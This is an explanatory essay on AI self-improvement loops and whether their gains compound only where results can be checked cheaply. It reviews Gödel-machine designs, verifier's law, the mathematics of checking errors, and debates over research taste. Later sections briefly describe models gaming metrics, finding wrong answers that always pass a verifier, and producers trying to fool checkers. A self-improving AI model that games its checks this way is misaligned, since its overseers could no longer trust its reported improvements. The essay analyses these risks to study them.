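# Whether AI self-improvement compounds only where results can be checked cheaply

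## How a self-improvement loop works and where checking enters

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to produce better AI systems, including better versions of themselves. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to write prose and code from huge amounts of text, or agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. They now write code, run experiments and generate training data for their successors. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the term in nearly the same way and adds that the company has not reached that point.

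In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make." Yudkowsky (2013) reprints the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many people have since questioned what Good took to be unquestionable. A machine that designs a successor also has to find out whether the successor is better, and Good's paragraph does not explain how.

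### The four steps

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system proposes a change, and someone or something checks it. Changes that pass go into the system or its successor, and the others are dropped. The next proposal starts from the updated system, and the cycle repeats.

For example, a coding agent might try to speed up the search function on a shop's website, which takes two seconds to return results. The agent rewrites the function, and a test program runs 500 known queries through the new version and compares its answers with the correct ones, while a timer measures the speed. Nobody needs to read the code or the results. If every answer matches and the time has dropped to 1.5 seconds, the agent keeps the new version, and its next rewrite has to be faster than 1.5 seconds. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

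This loop improves a website, though, not the agent's own programming ability. Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is closer to self-improvement. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. The agent keeps an edit if it lowers this number and reverts it otherwise. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the program, estimates about twelve experiments an hour. Kept edits accumulate in the script, as Karpathy explains in the announcement quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The five-minute score is a proxy measure, a quick substitute for the quality one cares about, which here would be the result of a long training run. The agent that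 makes the edits is still a separate model, and the loop doesn't change it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that changes the proposer itself. The proposer is a coding agent made up of a fixed language model and the Python code that sets its tools and way of working. In each round, an agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The new version is then tested on a coding benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks with automatic scoring. Every version that can still edit code enters an archive, from which later rounds pick their starting points, favoring high scorers without excluding the rest. Keeping the lower scorers was useful, because the best agent's line of descent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench,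 a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. Newer models have since saturated that benchmark, so the experiment's design is now more informative than its scores.

### Gains made once and gains that compound

A loop can run for a long time without compounding. It compounds only if each round of improvement makes the next one faster, larger or less resource-intensive. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates the difference with money in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Total earnings after *t* years go from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, which is still a straight line. Someone else starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the holding grows as 100,000 × 1.04^*t* and doubles about every 18 years. In general, a constant rate of gain, d*y*/d*t*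 = *A*, gives *y* = *At*, while a rate proportional to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *Ay*, gives exponential growth.

A program can improve itself without the gains compounding. An optimizing compiler turns source code into faster machine code, and a programmer can run it on its own source code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which the first pass makes the compiler 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and later gains shrink to nothing. The pattern doesn't depend on these figures, because the new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimizations as the old one. This flattening of improvement while the loop keeps running is called saturation. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better."

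How far a self-improvement loop goes depends on how much each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky compares the problem to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose, likewise, that each gain in AI capability makes possible a further gain *k* times as large. At *k* = 0.5, all the later gains together never add up to more than the first. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the outcome as depending on whether this feedback outweighs diminishing returns, which arise because researchers pick the easy improvements first.

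Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine for a small test of whether gains feed later gains. They ran a second version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements never carried over to the agent making the changes. Its agents got better in the early rounds and then the gains tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is decent evidence of some feedback but not of acceleration, and they leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

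In every loop so far, people chose the measure of success beforehand and the system could not change it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, divides the field mainly into two kinds of improvement. Nearly all of the papers study the first kind, improvement against a fixed, external measure. The second is open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system may also change the criteria of improvement or the machinery that produces it. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes partway towards the second kind by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers had written by hand. A system that keeps building successors would probably have to adopt the second kind at some point, because a benchmark can't be used to compare candidates once they all get full marks, and someone then has to decide what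 the next one should measure.

### From proving to testing

The strictest check in the literature is proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, environment and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its running time. A built-in searcher goes through pairs of rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that switching now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available choice, relative to the axioms and the program's resources. The drawback is that the program must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, including those whose proofs exceed its time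 or memory.

Requiring such a proof would rule out nearly every change to today's systems. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which seems obviously useful but may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. No proof can settle this in advance, so they test each change and go by the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, lists further designs inspired by the Gödel machine, including Gödel Agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Testing lets the loop run but gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement, because a change can pass when the test has missed something. The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes, as its designers state openly, that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at improving its own code.

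A verifier is a program that checks a result against a fixed rule. Test suites, proof checkers and the rules of chess are examples. A learned judge is a model that people have trained or prompted to score results, with no guarantee that its scores are right. It can grade an essay, which a test suite cannot. In human review, a person reads the result and decides. Chen and colleagues rank the automatic signals from most to least reliable as proof checkers, tests and benchmarks (code can pass its tests and still be wrong), learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. The more reliable signals tend to cover fewer tasks. Few of the things people care about have a formal proof, while a model can attach a confidence score to almost anything.

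Reinforcement learning, a training method that works like the same loop on a small scale, also relies on checks. A system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The usual aim is to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, which is also the typical utility function in Schmidhuber's design. To train a language model on a mathematics problem, for example, the training program draws several written solutions from the model, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring solutions more likely. The scores determine how far the weights move, so there is no separate decision to keep a change. The reward can come from a verifier, a learned judge or human raters. Training takes a very large number of scores, so it matters how much effort each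 one takes.

### What a check costs

Checking can require someone with the right knowledge to read the result, and such people are few and slow. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as it produced more code. Checking can also take a lot of computing and time, even when no human judges anything. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, though most of its checks were automatic attempts at programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked in stages: ten tasks for every new agent, 50 more for those that could still edit code, and 200 in all only for the top performers.

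How much human judgment a check needs often has little to do with how much computing it needs. A reader can judge a short poem in a minute without a computer. Testing a new design for a large model may require no human judgment once a benchmark is in place, but training the model can still occupy many chips for weeks. Here, cheap verification means checking a result quickly, at low cost, without human judgment, and accurately enough to act on.

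A made-up example shows how much the cost of checking matters. Suppose each proposal costs $1 and one in 100 is an improvement. (Autoresearch seems to have done better. Mentat's *autoresearch* reports hundreds of edits over roughly two days, about twenty of which were kept.) Finding one improvement then takes 100 proposals on average, which cost $100. Checking them automatically at 1 cent each adds $1, so each improvement costs $101. Having an expert review them at $200 each adds $20,000, so each improvement costs $20,100. The automatic loop would find 199 improvements for the same money.

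Nearly all of the money in the expert's loop goes into checking, so cheaper proposals hardly help. Even if they were free, an improvement would cost $20,000. If the proposals were better, and one in ten were an improvement, the cost would fall to $2,010. Screening proposals with a rough automatic filter before the expert reads them would save almost as much. If the filter costs 1 cent per proposal and removes 90 of the 99 useless ones without losing the good one, the expert reads ten proposals instead of 100, and the improvement costs $2,101.

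All of this assumes the checks make no mistakes. If the 1-cent check passes every real improvement but also one in 100 of the useless proposals, about two proposals in every 100 get through, one good and one useless. Half of what the loop writes back is then useless, and later rounds build on it.

Checks that take a lot of time or money clearly slow a loop down. People disagree about whether AI self-improvement can compound only where checks are quick and inexpensive, as in code, mathematics and games, or also where quality depends on human judgment. Schlak (2026), in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, regards verification as the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. Yang thinks that a loop with no way to check whether its results are good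 may stop after one round. Others expect models to acquire the missing judgment, or expect slow and expensive checks to prolong the process without ending it.

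## The case that loops compound only where checking is cheap

People who say that AI self-improvement depends on cheap checking may mean that cheap checking lets a system get good at a task through practice, that a self-improvement loop stalls without it, or that a loop that has it will keep compounding. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish either of the others, because a model could train on arithmetic until it made no mistakes and still be no better at designing its successor.

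The argument from trainability has the most supporters. In a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, Karpathy says that a neural network can learn to do a verifiable task extremely well. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told a World Economic Forum audience in January 2026 that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output is verifiable, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to check it. He made no claim about compounding, and said it "remains to be seen" whether the self-improvement loop can close without a human.

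The claim that compounding requires checking is older than language models. Rich Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argued that an AI system can build up knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. If people have to find the errors, the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. One of his examples is the chess computer Deep Blue, which tested each possible move by searching ahead but scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it never tested. Sutton doesn't mention how much effort this checking takes.

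In *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, the economist Christian Catalini argues that gains accumulate without a human in the loop where checking takes almost no effort, as in mathematics and software. Where feedback takes years, as in business strategy, he writes that the loop "grinds to a halt." He also writes that progress in these slower fields runs at the speed of verification, which is a weaker claim, because a slow loop can still compound. His main example of a fast loop is an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The disproof is a real discovery in a field where results are easy to check, but the example includes no second round in which the model improves because of the first.

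### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the trainability claim most fully. His law is that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easy the results are to check. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties and says that all five hold for finding the smallest hexagon that can contain eleven hexagons of side 1, a packing problem of the kind that Google's evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve works on.

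- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Here, smaller is better.
- Speed: a check takes seconds. A program can quickly test whether the eleven pieces fit without overlapping.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the check tracks the real quality closely. The size of the outer hexagon is exactly what the puzzle asks about.
- Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them, so a slightly smaller hexagon scores slightly better.

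Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. Fast, parallel checks allow many updates. Low noise and a graded score make each update more informative.

Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and a good set of tests replaces a tedious reading of the code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players helps in checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player," but some answers won't be on it. The same preparation can also serve many checks. If an expert spends 40 hours writing tests and the tests then check 100,000 solutions, each check has used less than two seconds of the expert's time. So the set of easily checked tasks isn't fixed, although a system that outgrows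 its tests will need new ones, which also take work to prepare.

As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few widely used benchmarks can show whether training fails when checking is hard. The record is therefore good evidence that AI comes to solve easily checked tasks, but much weaker evidence about how it does on tasks that are hard to check.

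According to the law's second sentence, AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This is close to a claim that easy checking is enough for AI to solve a task, but it doesn't cover compounding. Alperen Keles objects to the general idea with the example of prime factorization, finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it was, and Keles says researchers know of no pattern a model could learn to exploit. In chess or programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts shows something about which choices worked. Keles therefore proposes that the limit is verifiable progress, not verifiability.

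Wei's wording mostly holds up against this objection, because factorization lacks a continuous reward and large cases may not be possible to solve in practice. The objection does refute the popular short version, that AI will master whatever it can check. Wei suggests that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples can supply a continuous reward, but the average is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds, since every version of a model that always fails scores zero.

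Keles also argues that a perfect proof checker doesn't supply the right theorem to prove. Someone still has to state what a piece of software should do, and two people would write different tests for the same system.

### Whether the record follows the quality of the checks

The survey by Chen and colleagues offers the broadest evidence that checking limits self-improvement. They rank checks by reliability, from proof checkers at the top to a model's own confidence at the bottom, and observe that published systems have demonstrated more improvement where the checks are more reliable. Systems that prove theorems or search for better programs have the most solid results, while those of automated scientists, whose papers must be judged for novelty and importance, are much less reliable.

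Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern across their 1,250 papers, not a measured law. The sample favors recent and busy topics, and 74% of the papers date from 2026. A single annotator classified the papers and made the corrections. The most advanced work happens inside companies that publish only part of it. Researchers may also choose topics for the same reason that loops succeed on them. Chen and colleagues suggest that work concentrates in code and mathematics because cheap verifiers make experiments there fast and publishable. More attempts would produce more successes even if the checks did not improve any individual attempt. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since reliable checks have an obvious way of helping, but nobody has separated the two effects.

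The theoretical work in the survey supports a narrower requirement than cheap checking. In one result, a model that trains on its own output degrades if the share of information from outside the loop shrinks toward zero. That information can come from an expert's verdict or a laboratory experiment, whatever the cost. Chen and colleagues say the minimum amount a loop needs is still unknown.

### The economics of checking

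If expensive checks also work, what matters is how their cost changes as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the whole economy as a race between two costs. The cost of automating task *i* is

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *H*<sub>*i*</sub> / [*K* × (*A* + *P*)],

where *H*<sub>*i*</sub> reflects how complex the task is to measure, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is private knowledge such as a firm's own data. The cost of verifying the result is

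*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* × *t*<sub>*i*</sub> / *S*,

where *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time until the truth about the result comes out, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is what that experience costs to hire. The time *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. It counts as a cost even when nobody is actively checking, because someone is liable for an undetected mistake throughout.

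Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of verification. Hiring more experienced checkers may not lower that cost either. Doubling a checker's experience halves *t*/*S*, but if such people charge three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI output counts as productive only on tasks where automation costs less than human labor and verification fits the budget. Firms may still deploy AI on other tasks, but the unverified output uses up resources and adds risk without adding value. They call verification the "weak link" because even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold back growth.

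Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. The model defines verification as dependent on human time, so a check that becomes automatic, such as a unit test, counts as execution instead. The model therefore explains what happens if some checking stays human, but it can't show how much will. Catalini and colleagues do discuss tools that make the behavior of AI systems easier for experts to inspect. They are more doubtful about using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. In his essay, Catalini allows one large exception. If simulations of markets, laboratories and societies became realistic enough, people could pay for computing instead of waiting years for results.

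The essay also counts AI research among the fields where results are easy to check, calling it "instantly benchmarked, self-grading." If that is right, AI self-improvement would be fast even though progress in much of the economy would be slower.

### How errors in checking can stop a loop

A quick, inexpensive check is of little use to a loop if it passes too many bad proposals. Suppose 1% of proposals are real improvements, and a check passes 95% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 95 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 16% of the 590 accepted changes are real improvements. If the check passed 0.1% of the bad proposals, about ten of them would get through, and 91% of the accepted changes would be real improvements.

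Whether the loop still advances depends on how much harm the bad changes do. With 495 bad changes for every 95 good ones, the bad changes cancel the gains if the average bad change does about a fifth as much harm as the average good one does good. At the lower rate of false passes, the average bad change would have to do nearly ten times as much harm as the average good one does good.

The same check also becomes less adequate as a loop runs. If the loop finds the easy improvements first, good proposals become rarer, while bad ones keep coming at about the same rate.

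| Proposals that are real improvements | Bad proposals that pass | Accepted changes that are real | Harm per bad change that cancels all gains (benefit of a good change = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 49% | 0.95 |

Generating more proposals doesn't solve this. Let *a* be the chance that a proposal is both good and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a system generates *N* independent candidates and picks at random among those that pass, its chance of picking a good one is

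(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

The chance of picking a good candidate never rises above *a*/*s*, which is 16% in the first example. With 100 candidates there is a 63% chance that at least one is good, and with 1,000 it is almost certain, but the chance of picking a good one stays at 16%. If a false pass also does damage, further attempts can make the result worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a model in which the best number of attempts is zero when a wrong answer that passes does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

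If checking errors were independent, requiring two passes would cut false passes from 5% to 0.25% and raise the share of passing results that are real improvements from 16% to 78%. But the same wrong answer tends to get past several checkers. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) measured how often running loops accept changes that don't help. Shawn gave small language models an editable prompt and had a separate model propose changes to it. The loop kept a change whenever the score rose on the same 40 problems, and Shawn then tested each accepted change on 120 fresh ones. In some runs, Shawn planted a harmful instruction so that removing it would be a large, known improvement, and 30% to 42% of the accepted changes were no improvement. In runs where no large improvement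 was available, 72% to 100% were no improvement. Noise caused these false passes. A score on 40 problems varies by chance, so a loop that makes many comparisons against it will keep many lucky changes.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports similar results with newer models on question answering and programming. When the loop kept every change that raised the score, 45.59% of accepted changes were not real improvements. Requiring stronger statistical evidence before accepting a change cut this to 2.78% and gave the largest average gain, 24.84 percentage points.

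These loops had automatic checks that were easy to run and still accepted many bad changes, so automation alone doesn't make a check accurate enough. But the errors didn't stop the loops. Under the simple rule in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about five points, which suggests that most of the bad changes did little harm. Shawn's remedy compares the old and new prompts on the same problems and accepts a change only when the evidence is strong. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule, but it misses some real gains. When Shawn made the planted improvement smaller, the stricter test captured 14 points of it and the simple rule captured 18. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adds another safeguard. The part of the system that proposes changes receives only a pass or fail result for each one, not its score, which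 makes it harder to fit proposals to the test questions.

Reinforcement learning tolerates checking errors much better than a loop that accepts or rejects single changes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with a faulty verifier and finds that the outcome depends on *J*, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Errors mainly slow learning if *J* is above zero, but the model gets worse if *J* is below zero. The check that passes 95% of good and 5% of bad proposals has a *J* of 0.90, so it would train a model well, although it fills an accept-or-reject loop with bad changes. It works for training because training averages over a huge number of scores, and correct answers score higher on average even when many individual scores are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same quantity on the assumption that errors depend only on whether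 the answer is correct. That assumption fails if the model discovers a kind of wrong answer that always passes, and averaging then reinforces the mistake.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the appeal of easy checking comes from the intuition that recognizing a good result takes less work than producing one. Wei gives Sudoku as an example but also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet that someone invented in a minute would take years.

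The P versus NP problem supports the intuition less than it seems to. It is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some easily checked problems are hard to solve. The conjecture that the answer is no has no bearing on problems that are hard to check, because NP contains, by definition, only problems with quickly checkable solutions.

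For some tasks, checking a result is harder than producing it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Defenders of the intuition that checking is easier reply that someone who commissions a program can insist on one that obviously stops, or on a proof that it does, and reject everything else. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but whoever multiplied them can hand over the factors.

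This reply works less well if the producer is trying to fool the checker, or if training has favored whatever gets past the checker. The checker then has to look everywhere, because the producer needs to hide only one flaw. A second AI system could search for flaws, and a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, for example by running the attack that a suspected security hole would allow. But finding and fixing flaws this way doesn't show that none are left.

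In a self-improvement loop, the difficulty of checking a new version depends on what the check has to establish. Finding out whether the version does better on average is usually easier than working out how to build it, because testers can measure average performance to a known accuracy on a sample of representative tasks. Finding out whether it has acquired a rare but serious fault is much harder. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 representative trials without a failure, even if an agent wrote the change in five minutes.

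## The case that judgment can be learned and the condition will loosen

People who doubt that AI self-improvement needs easy checking don't deny that such checking helps. Some expect models to learn the judgment that people now supply. Others think self-improvement can compound while people keep supplying that judgment, or that people can turn enough of it into scores that a program can train on.

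### Taste as one more ability

Research taste is judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that people still have better research taste than models. But it suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability," which models lack for a time and then acquire. Models once struggled to explain jokes, work out what another person believed, or solve linguistic riddles, and later got good at all three. The essay also cites an early sign of this in a test where models proposed the next step of a research session, though it calls the evidence narrow.

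Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks models might acquire taste if companies train them on many small research tasks with automatic scores, such as training a tiny language model faster. In an August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*), he says he expects the skill to transfer to the parts of AI research that are hard to score, and describes the likely transfer as "pretty good, but not amazing." He says it is hard to name a field without easy checks in which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4. His best guess is that AI will fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and outperform people at every job around 2033.

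All of this assumes that taste resembles the earlier skills and that current training methods can produce it. Favaro and Clark describe three scenarios, and in one of them the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one can't come from more computing power and data. Progress then stalls until someone has a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models. They think this unlikely, because every capability they can measure has kept improving along the same curve, including softer ones such as code quality. But that record covers only abilities that can be measured, so it is weak evidence about those that nobody knows how to score. The precedents are weak evidence for a similar reason, since a reader can tell in seconds whether someone has explained a joke correctly, but it can take years to find out whether a research problem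 was worth choosing.

Taste may also be several abilities that models acquire at different times. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that the models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The two studies differ on which part is hardest for models.

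### Compounding while people choose the direction

Even if models never acquire taste, Favaro and Clark expect the acceleration to compound. They write that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models already do this work well. People can then concentrate on choosing directions, which is a few percent of the work, and each person steers far more work than before.

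For this to continue, the human share has to stay small as everything else speeds up. Suppose that directing a 100-day project takes five days, and AI cuts the other 95 days to nothing. The project is now 20 times faster, but better AI can't shorten it further while directing it still takes five days. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this kind of limit and report that Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. Letting each person steer more work is also a one-time gain, which compounds only if the next model lets each person steer more again.

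Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is therefore consistent in accepting that self-improvement is real while denying that it leads to a fast takeoff, a sudden runaway in capability. On the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the evaluation group METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

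### Mathematics as a preview

Patel was the skeptic in the August debate, but by November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. Mathematics, where an AI system had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, did much to persuade him. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but replies that AI solved the problem without that ability.

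Patel thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures is only partly useful to them. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Persistently searching for and connecting known ideas would therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians. Patel's example is the Transformer. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers had recognized the value of attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If so, even some breakthroughs may depend less on rare insight than Favaro and Clark suggest.

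Patel keeps the condition that results must take few resources to check, and claims that AI research meets it. The argument therefore depends on how closely AI research resembles the checkable part of mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, attributes AI's success there to a combination of features: people agree on what counts as a correct proof, a proof needs no experiment, and there is a large supply of good data. He finds AI much weaker on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world, or have little data. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but can take a lot of computing. Greenblatt considers it easier than mathematics in one respect, because someone trying to double the speed of training can see when they are halfway there, while there is often no way to tell how close an unfinished proof is to completion.

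Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before a model can improve on a metric, someone has to define it, and Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into metrics that models can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training and how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that real advances show up on many metrics at once. For example, researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

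This answer is convincing for the first stage of training, where predicting text is the goal itself, but less so for general judgment. As Patel says, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects that to change because GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, and he thinks automated research could produce another improvement that large within a year.

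### Many trials in place of good judgment

A researcher with poor judgment can still succeed by running more experiments. Sherburn defines experimental taste in terms of this trade-off, so that someone who reaches an expert's score with half as much computing, counting experiments run one after another, has twice the expert's taste. Taste in this sense multiplies the value of computing.

How well a model can make up for weaker judgment by running more trials depends on the price of a trial. Suppose one in ten of an expert's experiments succeeds and one in 50 of a model's. On average, the expert needs ten trials for a success and the model needs 50. At $100 a trial, the model's 40 extra trials cost $4,000, which may be less than the expert's time is worth. At $10 million a trial, they cost $400 million.

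Greenblatt says that plentiful computing also lets researchers "paper over" mistakes, such as badly chosen settings that would otherwise hide a good idea. But he says decisions about the largest experiments are probably the hardest part of AI research to verify, because a company gets only a few tries. Companies can respond by training smaller models and running more rounds, though this sacrifices some final performance. Greenblatt thinks they already do this, and that it partly explains why a million output tokens (short pieces of text) cost about $30 with GPT-4 and only about $50 with Anthropic's much later Mythos. The method works as long as results from small models predict results from large ones.

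Extra trials also don't help if the model never proposes the right kind of idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved at most 15% of the published technique's gain. These results are early and cover a single target, so a larger search might still succeed, but they count against the idea that a few thousand dollars' worth of trials can replace a good researcher. Sherburn's trade-off applies to a fixed problem with a score, and people have to choose both beforehand.

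### Outcomes as training data

Some judgments are hard to check when someone makes them but much easier to check later, once a method has worked or failed, or other researchers have cited a paper or ignored it. A model can train on records of such outcomes until it can predict them in seconds. The slow checking was already done to produce those records, so the self-improvement loop can use the model's predictions instead of waiting for new outcomes.

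*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas to predict which idea in a pair did better in experiments. A pair might be two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. Without such training, leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could look up papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a predictor on outcomes from public leaderboards and proposes using it to reward research agents, but leaves open how well it would pick ideas in practice.

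*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge to recognize, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers from the same field and year has many more citations. It then uses the judge's verdicts as the reward for training a second model to propose ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the standing of the journals that published the work instead of citations, in eight fields.

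These methods work only if the recorded outcomes reflect real quality and the future resembles the past. Citations partly reflect fashion, so a model trained to maximize them may learn to propose fashionable ideas. The records are also one-sided, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and nobody knows how a rejected project would have turned out. Some outcomes come too late to train on. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel discusses conceptual breakthroughs that can take a century to verify.

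A model trained on past results to predict which ideas will work should do best in experimental AI research, where many results arrive within days or weeks. But a self-improvement loop could run those experiments itself, so the predictor would mainly save computing there. It would add more in fields where outcomes take years, though past results in those fields are also the least likely to be a good guide to new ideas.

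### Paying experts to write scored tasks

Companies can also pay people to create the scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, say it sells environments and tasks. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of Excel or a software project. A task is an instruction with a grader, which scores the result. In a copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal, a task might be to find several companies' growth rates over five years, and the grader compares the answers with the correct figures. For less clear-cut work, the grader may be a model that applies an expert's list of criteria.

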